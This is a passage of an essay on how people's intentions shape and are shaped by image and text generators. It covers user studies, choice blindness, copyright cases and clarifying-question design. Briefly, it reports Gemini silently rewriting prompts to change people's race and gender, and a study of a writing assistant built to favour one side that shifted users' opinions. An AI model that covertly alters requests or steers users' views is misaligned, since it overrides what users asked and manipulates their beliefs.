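The gap between the 37% and the 4% and 15% doesn't show that people exaggerate, because the similarity measure covers the whole picture, including parts that a real user wouldn't care about. A person who asked for a bedroom with a fireplace may be fully satisfied with a lovely room that looks nothing like anyone's target. But the participants had no record of their original idea to check against. One said that a question about lighting made them realise they cared about it, so at least part of their standard for judging the images had formed during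 the task. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people already have preferences to uncover.

### Varied pictures and separate ideas

Two other experiments on open tasks gave people more variety to react to. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects what a batch of generated pictures has in common and then varies it. For example, if every picture of an ancient artist shows an old man with a beard, the next batch might include a young woman carving stone.

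Twenty-eight people used POET, a tool added to an image model, for tasks such as advertising a coffee machine or inventing a superhero. They started from a prompt and pictures that the researchers supplied, and could write up to five new prompts, stopping early if they were satisfied. On average, they rated the pictures made with POET 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than those made with the same image model alone. They also finished in 0.86 fewer rounds, though that difference could be due to chance.

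In a second comparison, both systems also took account of which earlier pictures the person had liked and disliked. People needed 1.35 fewer rounds with the version that added variety, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and their satisfaction was again about 0.65 points higher. Variety apparently made it more likely that at least one picture in a batch would appeal, even though more of the pictures missed the point.

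Participants' satisfaction in this study doesn't clearly show that they reached an intended result, because their criteria kept changing. Many began with curiosity and few requirements, and became more specific as they went. One man was pleased to see coffee drinkers of different ages and immediately wanted them in different places too, so when he stopped he was judging the pictures by a standard he hadn't had at the start.

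In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), Wen, Phung and colleagues, a different team from the one behind adaptive prompt elicitation, compared ChatGPT with a system called HAICo. Before generating any picture, HAICo shows a grid of ideas drawn from distant subjects such as mythology or internet culture. After the user chooses an idea and sees a picture of it, the system turns each request for a change into menus of specific options. Users can return to the ideas at any time.

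Twenty-four people, mostly from computer science and none with formal training in art, used both systems to make posters promoting habits such as spending less time on phones. The systems used the same image models, so they differed mainly in their interfaces.

People explored an average of 2.88 separate ideas with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT, and wrote 1.56 refinement prompts per idea with HAICo, compared with 2.94 with ChatGPT. Five raters who didn't know which system had produced which poster gave the HAICo posters higher scores for novelty, 3.22 out of 5 compared with 2.41. Their scores for how well the posters would promote the habit didn't differ significantly.

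Having other people rate the posters reduces the problem of people judging their own success but doesn't eliminate it. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, although each one's own posters made up less than 5% of the pool. The raters could judge whether a poster was original, but not whether it was what its maker wanted. Participants may have made fewer refinements because they needed fewer changes or because they moved on to the next idea. Two participants felt they were mostly choosing among the system's ideas, while two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT. Five said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear idea of what they wanted, which suggests that a grid of ideas helps more when a person's intent is less formed.

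### Edits that change too much

In the copying experiments, the model had no memory of earlier attempts. Jahani and colleagues noticed that scores dipped on the second attempt, probably because many people referred back to their first prompt. Current chatbots keep the conversation and can edit an existing picture, so a user can ask for one change at a time, which works only if the model leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

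Repeated attempts don't always reach the intended result. In the HAICo study, 10 of the 24 participants described refining pictures in ChatGPT as unpredictable. Four said it changed things they had wanted to keep, five said it ignored specific instructions, and four had to describe the whole picture again. One participant began adding "do not change the previous elements, only add". HAICo's menus didn't fully solve the problem, as four participants reported that its edited pictures didn't always reflect the options they had selected. These are recollections from interviews, so we can't tell from them what proportion of edits went wrong. The study also used image models from 2025.

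Even a low rate of unwanted changes can stop progress. Suppose a parent cares about ten features of the cat pirate. Each edit has an 80% chance of fixing one wrong feature and a 10% chance of spoiling each feature that was already right. With three features right, an edit fixes 0.8 on average and spoils 0.3, so the picture improves. With eight right, it fixes 0.8 and spoils 0.8, so edits bring no improvement on average. If the chance of spoiling each feature fell to 5%, the parent could expect to get nearly all ten right.

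This example is invented, but it gives one reason repeated edits might stop improving the result before it reaches the goal, even when the person knows exactly what they want and can say it. It also explains why it helps to mask the part that should change, or to save each good version before asking for the next edit. Accidental changes do less harm to someone without a fixed goal, who may prefer the result.

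### The same test with prose

All of these experiments used pictures, and a copying task is harder to set up for prose. A participant who can see the target text can paste it into the prompt, so the task wouldn't measure how well they can describe it. An experimenter could take the text away after one reading, but would then be testing memory as well. The experimenter could instead require participants to describe the text without quoting it.

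Scoring would also be difficult, because embeddings can match closely even when two texts express different ideas. A story with the right plot could score well even if its narrator sounded completely wrong. The narrator's voice would be what mattered to a novelist who wants a narrator slightly less sure of herself.

Iteration also works differently for prose than for images. A writer who dislikes one sentence in a draft can retype it and leave the rest unchanged, while someone who can't draw and wants to correct an eyebrow has to ask the model for another attempt. With short texts, people can therefore fix by hand whatever still differs from what they intended.

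## Whether the output moved towards the wish or the wish towards the output

A person who ends a session happy with a picture may have brought the picture closer to what they wanted, or may have come to want something closer to the picture. They are equally happy either way, so satisfaction ratings from user studies can't show which happened.

A person can end up satisfied with a picture in three ways. In *discovery*, the person already had the preference and the picture made them aware of it. A parent sees a picture of a cat standing lopsidedly and realises that the family cat has always stood like that. Shown a thousand pictures at the start, the parent would have picked one like this. In *formation*, the person had no such preference but finds something in the picture worth wanting, and would still think so after seeing the alternatives. In *settling*, the person accepts the picture because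 it was available, and would have accepted a different one if the model had produced it.

People often settle knowingly. A parent who decides at midnight that the picture will do hasn't changed their mind about what they wanted. Settling is harder to detect when the wish itself shrinks to match what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called such a wish an adaptive preference. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought a learned preference should survive when the options change back, while an adaptive one tends to reverse. If the fox happily ate the grapes once someone lifted him up to them, his dislike of them was adaptive.

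### Two parents and one vague idea

Suppose two parents, Ana and Ben, each type "cat pirate". They start with the same vague idea of a funny picture for a six-year-old. Ana's first picture shows a fat orange cat asleep on a treasure chest, and Ben's shows a thin black cat scowling from the rigging. After ten rounds of choosing and rewording, Ana has a sleeping cat with a parrot on its stomach, Ben has a scowling captain in an enormous hat, and both are delighted.

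The two parents started with the same wish, so their results differed because of the random seeds. Either parent's wish may have changed to match the picture, or the original wish may have been loose enough to fit both cats. One way to find out is to show each parent both pictures.

| Reaction to seeing both pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each would be happy with either | The original idea covered both, and neither wish moved |
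| Both prefer the scowling captain | Ana settled without knowing it |
| Each prefers their own | Each formed a new preference, or grew attached to a picture they had worked on |

The last result is the hardest to interpret. Ana may say that a sleeping pirate is the better joke because pirates are supposed to be busy. If she would have preferred it for that reason on seeing both pictures for the first time, she has a good reason for her preference. If she would have found the captain funnier, the half hour she spent on the sleeping cat is probably affecting her judgement.

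Ana's preference is no worse for having depended on a seed. People love particular songs partly because they happened to hear them, and they can still have good reasons for loving them. But if Ana would have ended up just as pleased whichever of a hundred pictures she had seen first, her pleasure is poor evidence that the model gave her what she originally wanted.

### Defending a choice one did not make

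Ana's explanation of the joke is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

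People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to only about 26%. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

The participants were judging strangers, with nothing at stake, so many of their preferences were probably weak. A parent who wants a grey, one-eyed cat would notice an orange one. But image generators can make smaller substitutions without any trickery. A parent who asks for a bigger hat may not notice that the edit also changed the cat's expression, and may later praise the new expression as though they had wanted it.

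In a follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues had people choose again between the same pairs of faces after the trick. People more often picked the face they had first rejected. Their preference had moved towards what they had received, even though they had learned nothing new about it.

Ordinary choices, with no trick, are harder to study. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people who choose between two things they rated equally tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this can happen even if the preference never changes. Suppose someone likes one poster at 5.4 and another at 4.6, but first rates both 5. They will probably choose the poster they like more. If they then rate the posters 5.4 and 4.6, the choice will seem to have changed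 their preference, even though it only revealed it.

Researchers can correct for this by having a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. If the ratings spread further apart in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second, the choice caused the extra spread. Maya Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies with such a correction in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021) and found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing a picture therefore probably makes people like it somewhat more than they already did.

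### Staying close to the first example

Designers call blind adherence to an idea they have already seen "fixation". David Jansson and Steven Smith demonstrated it in *Design Fixation* (1991) by giving some designers an example solution and others only the problem. Both groups produced about as many designs, but those who had seen the example copied its features. When the task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup, some copied the example's straw, although the instructions ruled out straws.

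Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether an image generator helps people move beyond an example they have seen. They gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. Twenty worked without help, twenty could use Google's image search, and twenty could use Midjourney.

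According to the study's statistical model, a typical sketch had about 3.3 of the robot's 14 features when people worked without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Fixation was therefore worse with Midjourney than with no help, but the estimates for Midjourney and image search overlap heavily, so the harm may come from looking at pictures of any kind. The evidence that Midjourney users had fewer and less varied ideas was weaker, and the loss of originality was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

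The Midjourney users' prompts partly explain the result. They averaged 3.5 words, 44% of them repeated a word from the instructions, and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a similar term. Of the images, 44% showed humanoid robots like the example. One participant said of the method, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

Others moved on from the robot but became fixated on something else. One typed "goddess", sketched a woman's face, and then drew three more that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. The participants were drawing on paper, so Midjourney didn't limit what they could draw, and its images must have narrowed their ideas. But another participant did not become fixated, and went from "dragon" to a robot based on Einstein to an abstract design that resembled neither.

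The experiment measured resemblance, and participants had been asked for many different ideas, so staying with one meant failing the task. Someone who needs a single good avatar might reasonably draw the goddess four times. The study didn't test whether people liked what they drew better than what they would have drawn alone, which would distinguish settling from forming a new preference.

A study of writing gives more direct evidence of changed minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. An opinion is part of what an essay is supposed to express, so the assistant had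 changed what these writers wanted to say.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, compared 118 people in India and the United States writing with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing style more like the Americans'. This doesn't show that the writers' preferences changed, because they may have still preferred their own style and accepted the suggestions to save time.

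### Accidents in the studio

Artists have long changed their aims in response to accidents. Francis Bacon told the critic David Sylvester that *Painting* (1946), in which a man sits under an umbrella in front of a carcass, began as an attempt to paint a bird alighting on a field. The marks he had made suggested a different picture, and he painted that instead. If Bacon didn't settle for less, it seems unfair to say that Ana did because she changed her aim in response to the sleeping cat.

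The difference is why the person gave up the first idea. Bacon could have gone back to the bird the next morning, but preferred what he had found. A parent who abandons the lopsided stance after twenty failed rounds does so because the model didn't produce it. One possible test is to offer the person their original idea, well executed and at no further effort, and see whether they would swap it for the new picture. Their choice would show whether they had come to prefer the new picture or had settled for it.

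The test depends on remembering the original idea, and people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable. Even Bacon's story is only his recollection. People can write down what they want in a sentence or two before generating anything and compare the result with that, though they may have nothing more specific in mind than "funny".

Waiting can help too. The American photographer Garry Winogrand often left his film undeveloped for a year or more, so that his mood on the day he took a picture wouldn't affect his judgement of it. Someone who still likes a generated picture after a month, when they see it next to the ones they rejected, has better evidence that they didn't choose it because they were tired.

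A model's surprises tend towards its defaults, whereas a drip of paint has no tendency to land where most people would like it. People who follow a model's surprises are therefore likely to end up with similar pictures. Ana can have excellent reasons for liking a sleeping cat on a treasure chest, and hundreds of other parents may reach the same picture for the same reasons.

### Whether choosing makes a picture one's own

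A photographer who takes 36 pictures and prints one seems to make that picture hers partly by choosing it. Winogrand died in 1984 leaving about 2,500 rolls of undeveloped film. Curators later had them developed and chose pictures to exhibit, and critics have argued over whether those pictures fully count as Winogrand's work, since he never selected them. He had pressed the shutter every time, so the critics' doubts suggest that choosing is part of photography.

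In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal, signed "R. Mutt" and titled *Fountain*, to an exhibition in New York. An unsigned defence in a magazine he helped to edit said it didn't matter whether Mutt had made it with his own hands, because "He CHOSE it." Many people accept *Fountain* as Duchamp's work, but nobody credits him with the urinal's shape. Choosing it made him responsible for presenting it as art, not for its design.

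Copyright law has to decide who is responsible for the details a prompt leaves open. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains why the Office thinks prompts alone don't make someone an author. The Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with a string of photographic terms. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt asked for, and a human hand was holding the newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, and running it again produced a very different cat.

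The Office compares prompting with commissioning an artist. American courts have held that a person who gives someone else detailed directions isn't the author unless carrying them out is "rote or mechanical". The Office thinks a prompter has less control than a client, who can oversee and understand what a human artist is doing. It also thinks revising the prompt doesn't strengthen a claim to authorship, because each revision leaves the result to chance again and copyright doesn't reward effort.

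Some people who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office proposed what it calls "authorship by adoption", in which a person becomes the author of something unplanned by accepting it. The idea goes back to a 1951 appeals court ruling on engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that if a clap of thunder startled an engraver into making an accidental variation, he could adopt it as his own and copyright it. The Office rejects the view that adoption alone is enough to claim a generated image. It cites the law professor Daniel Gervais, who argued that if he went to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and found one, he wouldn't be its author.

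Gervais's example is a good objection to the claim that choosing alone is authorship. The painting in the gallery was finished before the shopper arrived, so the example fits someone who takes the first picture from "cat pirate" better than someone who has steered the output through many rounds. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association gave the Office the opposite comparison, likening the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches the picture in mind. But a painter's earlier dabs stay on the canvas, while a new prompt may replace the whole image. A user who selects images that keep the cat grey while varying its hat falls somewhere between the shopper and the painter.

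The Office does recognise some choices. It registered a comic book as a compilation because a person had chosen the generated images and arranged them alongside her own text. It also thinks tools for marking and regenerating part of an image can give users enough control over individual elements. Law professor Edward Lee, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), welcomes this but objects that selecting and editing can't be separated from repeated prompting. Someone who marks a cat's face and regenerates it ten times is both prompting repeatedly and choosing among the results.

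The photographer is an imperfect example for the argument for adoption. The Office attributes her authorship mainly to the angle, location, speed and exposure she set, so she is the author of all 36 frames, including the 35 she throws away. Choosing one may complete the work as art, but she was already its author in law.

A Chinese court gave the prompter's decisions more weight. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that an image made with Stable Diffusion had copyright and that the user was its author. The user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result further, and the court found that the image reflected his personal expression. The ruling isn't a binding precedent in China. Japanese guidelines from 2024 also list choosing among several outputs as a factor in whether a generated work has copyright.

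### *Allen* and *Thaler*

Jason Allen prompted Midjourney and chose among its outputs at length to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the work, and Allen's suit is now before the federal court in Colorado. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he asked the court in August 2025 to overturn the refusal. The Copyright Office replied in January with *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

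Allen entered prompts at least 624 times and got four images each time. Choosing one picture out of about 2,500 conveys at most 11.3 bits of information, roughly as much as two or three words of English, so most of what he contributed must have come through the prompts. He then had Midjourney make variations of a picture he had chosen, picked one, and edited it in Photoshop. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering his edits if he disclaimed the generated image, but he declined.

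The government argues that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true, but the earlier prompts could easily have affected how Allen wrote the 624th. The variations also resembled the picture he had chosen, so at least one of his choices carried over into the next set of images. The government's broader argument, that his prompts were ideas and Midjourney produced the expression, doesn't depend on this point.

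Allen's lawyer told the Office that Allen had accepted the image because he was attracted to it and it was "similar to what he intended to create". The first reason would apply even if his aim had changed completely over 624 prompts, while the second implies that the picture had moved towards what he wanted. Outsiders can't check, because Allen wouldn't disclose the prompts, which he compared to the secret of a magic trick. The Office's test of authorship doesn't depend on which one moved, so it may recognise a photographer whose best picture was an accident but not a parent who gets exactly the cat they imagined.

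The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and in July Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) said Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal. A decision may leave much unresolved, because the court is reviewing whether the Office acted reasonably and lawfully on the record it had. The government also says the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let people edit images in plain English.

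Some reports treat a different case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as settling the matter. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its author. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Confirms Artificial Intelligence Tools Cannot Register Copyright* quotes his application, which said that an algorithm had "autonomously created" the picture. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2025 that a work must have a human author in the first instance. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

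The refusal ends Thaler's attempt to register the picture and leaves the appeals court's ruling in force. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court didn't address that ruling, so the refusal doesn't mean the Court agrees with it. The refusal also leaves open how much prompting, choosing or editing would make a person the author, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked alone. He later argued that he was the author, but the appeals court declined to consider this because he hadn't properly raised it before the Office. The Colorado court hearing Allen's case is in a different federal circuit, so its judge may find the *Thaler* ruling persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

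## Whether a model should ask, guess or show alternatives

How close people get to what they want also depends on how developers design a system to handle what a prompt leaves open. If someone types "Write a toast for Taylor", a chatbot can ask whether the toast should be funny or moving. It can write one toast and let the person object. It can write several that differ on purpose, perhaps one funny, one moving and one very short. Or the system can expand the prompt first, so that the model receives a request for a warm, humorous two-minute toast to a retiring colleague and the person sees only the toast.

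Silent expansion is a kind of guess, but it is written in plain words that the person could have read and corrected if the system had shown them. Systems can also combine these responses, for example by putting a question below a first draft.

### When a question pays

Suppose the person knows whether they want a funny toast or a moving one but didn't say which. Reading the wrong toast and asking for another takes them three minutes, and answering a question takes one. If the model has a chance *p* of guessing right, a guess takes the person 3(1 − *p*) minutes on average. That is 0.9 minutes when *p* is 70%, so the model should guess, but 1.5 minutes when *p* is 50%, so it should ask. Asking and guessing take the same time on average when *p* is two-thirds.

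Whether the model should ask depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. If a user can dismiss a wrong picture in twenty seconds, a one-minute question never saves time, however likely the guess is to be wrong. If a wrong chapter takes half an hour to read, the question saves time on average unless the guess has at least about a 97% chance of being right.

However, *p* is hard to know. A model may make nineteen out of twenty toasts funny, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this person wants a funny one. A system that used that frequency as *p* would ask least often where its defaults are strongest.

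An answer such as "funny" may also settle less than it seems to, because the model can still choose the wrong jokes. If the answer raises the chance of success from *p* to *p*′, asking takes 1 + 3(1 − *p*′) minutes on average, so it saves time only when 3(*p*′ − *p*) is greater than 1. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 80% saves 0.9 minutes, slightly less than the minute spent asking.

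### When the person has no answer yet

If the person hasn't formed a preference, asking takes a minute and *p*′ is no higher than *p*. Strictly speaking, *p* isn't defined yet, because there is no right guess. The person may shrug or say "funny" because they felt they had to answer, and the system will then treat "funny" as a requirement.

A draft still takes three minutes of the person's time, but they can learn something from it even if they reject it. A joke about Taylor's golf swing may make them realise that Taylor would hate to be teased in front of colleagues. Kim and colleagues describe an imagined essayist who also found out what they wanted by reacting to drafts.

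Some questions work partly as drafts because they give the person something to react to. In Wen and colleagues' study of illustrated questions, for example, one question made a participant realise they cared about lighting. An open question such as "What tone would you like?" offers much less to react to.

The sum leaves out one drawback of showing a single draft, which is that people tend to copy features of the first example they see. Showing several drafts gives them something to compare it with. Prose takes much longer to compare than pictures, so four opening lines may work better than four whole toasts. The system also has to plan how the drafts differ, because three funny toasts are no more useful than one to someone who would have preferred a moving toast.

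### Agents that ask before they draw

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes image systems from Google DeepMind that ask questions about a prompt. A language model first turns the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. For "a rabbit and a cat", the graph includes both animals and details the prompt doesn't mention, such as the time of day, the style or perhaps an owner.

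For each attribute, the language model lists possible values with probabilities, such as 61% for brown fur. It also estimates how important each item is, so that doubt about the cat's colour counts for more than doubt about the carpet's. The system can then ask about an attribute that is both important and uncertain, offering likely answers to choose from. Users can also correct the graph directly. The system adds each answer or correction to the prompt and builds a new graph. The probabilities are the language model's estimates and don't measure what the image model would draw from the original prompt.

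Hahn and colleagues compared three ways of writing the questions. In each test, a language model played a user with a fixed target picture and a detailed description of it, and the conversation ran for 15 turns. The table shows average scores, out of 1, on their own benchmark, DesignBench, which Wen and colleagues later used.

| Source of the questions | Match to the full description | Similarity to the target picture |
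|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt only) | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Fixed rules applied to the graph | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| A language model with the graph | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| A language model with general advice, without the graph | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The best system satisfied the description almost completely but closed only about a third of the gap in visual similarity, because even a long description leaves much of a picture unspecified.

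The graph was a poor guide to what to ask. The language model that used it relied too heavily on the importance estimates, which were sometimes wrong, and the fixed rules led to very narrow questions. The graph may still be useful as a display, because it lets people see and correct an assumption without waiting for a question about it.

For another set of pictures, the Gemini language model wrote the detailed descriptions by embellishing short human captions, and it also wrote the questions. A model can probably write questions about details it invented more easily than about details a person cares about. The best system scored 0.78 for matching those descriptions but 0.66 on a set with human-written descriptions, although the pictures differed too.

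Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least monthly. Of these, 55% said that having to revise prompts repeatedly frustrated them often or very often. Clarifying questions at least "could help", according to 91%, including 59.5% who thought they were likely or very likely to help. Respondents were judging proposed features, so the survey measured their expectations, not whether the questions improved their pictures.

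The simulated users could answer every question because they had a target. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real users may have no image in mind, and suggest that the questions and the graph could give them ideas. In Wen and colleagues' study, real people with open tasks found only about half of the questions useful.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. When a request is unclear, it directs a model to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the calculation above. Usually the model should attempt the task and mention what further information would help. For instance, if someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and state that assumption.

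Two of the examples involve creative work. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should first ask about the tone and special memories, because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". When a user wants a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day, the model should write three versions with different emphases and then ask about the brand, and it fails if it writes a tweet that only repeats the offer.

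OpenAI doesn't explain why one request calls for a question and the other for alternatives. The reason may be that only the person writing the card knows about the holiday when the car broke down, so the model couldn't supply that detail by writing more drafts. The tweet mostly involves a choice of tone, and the user can read three versions in seconds. By the same reasoning, someone who hasn't decided on the card's tone might do better with three opening lines than with a question about tone.

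Under the guidance, models should generally assume that a user's preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", which favours typical details. But in creative work they should aim for "delightful surprise" and avoid always choosing the most predictable option. When the output will go to a program rather than a person, the model should proceed without asking, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous.

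These examples come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but describe changes to other matters, such as teenage users and false premises. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. It also describes the Spec as partly a target that OpenAI's models don't yet fully meet, so ChatGPT may not always behave as OpenAI intends in the Valentine's example.

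Anthropic takes a different approach to such guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons so that models can apply broad principles to new situations. It accepts that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps them for some especially high-stakes cases.

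On this approach, the model has to judge from general principles whether to ask or start writing when someone wants a poem but doesn't know what it should be about, because the stakes aren't high. Principles may work better than examples for requests that no example resembles. But examples are easier to check, because anyone can type in the Valentine's request and see whether the model asks a question, while two people could easily disagree about whether it had applied a principle well. The approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

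### Hidden expansion and the Gemini dispute

Silently expanding a prompt takes none of the user's time, and it can help a model follow a complete prompt. It can also add details the user didn't want, as happened in the experiment where people tried to copy pictures. OpenAI notes that its Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so it may not apply to a rewriter in front of an image model. Still, if a chatbot should state its assumption about Rochester, it seems an image system should also state its assumptions about a face.

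The best-known dispute about such changes arose in early 2024, when Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in its pictures without being asked to. Some of the pictures showed Nazi soldiers as people of colour. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the change as an attempt to address a real problem, since image models tend to under-represent minorities and fall back on stereotypes. It provoked a backlash from critics such as Elon Musk, who saw it as part of a culture war.

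One explanation was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had overlooked prompts for which a range was clearly wrong. Shaw and colleagues doubt that people will always agree on which prompts those are. They point to the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with people of colour playing the Founding Fathers. They think Google's mistake was to alter people's requests without involving them. *Hamilton* supports this view because its audience knows the casting is deliberate, while someone who doesn't know that a system changed their request can't tell whether the result is deliberate or an error.

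### Disagreeing with the user openly

Shaw and colleagues also criticise the opposite ideal, in which a system gives people exactly the picture they intended, because they worry that it entrenches intentions based on stereotypes. Their alternative draws on Chantal Mouffe's theory of agonistic pluralism, which holds that democracies should channel conflict between respectful opponents rather than try to eliminate it.

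The "agonistic" interface searches Wikipedia for pages related to the subject of the prompt. It ranks the relevant pages by controversy, measured as the number of edits per editor, and keeps the top 20. A language model then uses sections of those pages to write interpretations that conflict with what an average person might picture, each with a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...". The user must choose an interpretation, and can edit it, before the system generates full results.

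Shaw and colleagues tested this with 29 students at one American university. Each chose a subject involving people, such as World War II or "a Korean person", and made a collage of ten pictures with a plain image generator. They then tried to improve the collage with three other interfaces, in varying order. The researchers interviewed the students as they worked and classified their reasons for adding each picture.

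| Interface | Treatment of the prompt | Pictures replaced, on average | Added pictures that the person already intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Used as written | – | 98% |
| Diverse | Rewritten automatically to vary descent and gender | 1.7 | 95% |
| Reformulative | More detailed versions to choose from | 2.9 | 90% |
| Agonistic | Contested interpretations to choose from | 3.1 | 67% |

With the agonistic interface, people added 19% of the pictures as valid interpretations they hadn't had in mind, and another 4% after finding a mistake in their original idea or changing it substantially. One participant asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, picturing a group of white men around a table. After the system presented Haiti's declaration, the participant realised that many countries have one and called their approach narrow-minded.

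Compared with the plain generator, the students felt less in control with the automatic rewriting and more in control with the agonistic interface. This suggests that a system can challenge people's intentions without making them feel overruled. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the changes, because the automatic rewriting also produced less believable pictures. One student said its version of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as though "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period". The rewriter used an instruction reportedly leaked from OpenAI's DALL-E, so it only approximated what Gemini did.

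The main measure also favours the agonistic interface, because the researchers designed that interface to make people rethink their pictures and then counted how often they did. Rethinking a picture doesn't necessarily improve it. One student preferred the ordinary suggestions because they covered more than the subject's harsh realities. Another noticed that their collage of Arab people included nobody from Sudan, considered adding a picture of a Sudanese Arab, and then rejected it as unfamiliar.

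People's assumptions about these topics matter to others, but a parent who wants a grey, one-eyed cat pirate for a six-year-old's party has little use for Wikipedia's most disputed pages about piracy.

### Following the request exactly

The argument for doing exactly what someone asks is that they usually know their purpose better than the system can infer it. A history teacher may need accurate pictures of Nazi soldiers, and a satirist may want a stereotyped doctor to mock the stereotype. When a developer makes the system alter requests to improve them, a mistake can also affect millions of people at once.

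OpenAI applies this principle to requests to translate or reformat a text, where the model shouldn't change anything else. In one example, a developer asks for type annotations in some code and wants nothing else in the reply, and the model should leave a likely bug alone. If the request comes up in a chat, the model should still leave the bug in place but point it out. An image system could likewise draw the founders as requested and mention another interpretation underneath.

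But following a request exactly settles only the details it specifies. "Nazi soldiers" refers to a particular historical group, so Gemini's altered pictures didn't satisfy the prompt. "A doctor" leaves sex, age and descent open, so the system has to choose them. Drawing the model's default doctor every time is no more faithful to the prompt than drawing four different doctors, which gives the user a choice. If the system expands the prompt instead, it can show the new wording so the user can delete anything they didn't mean.
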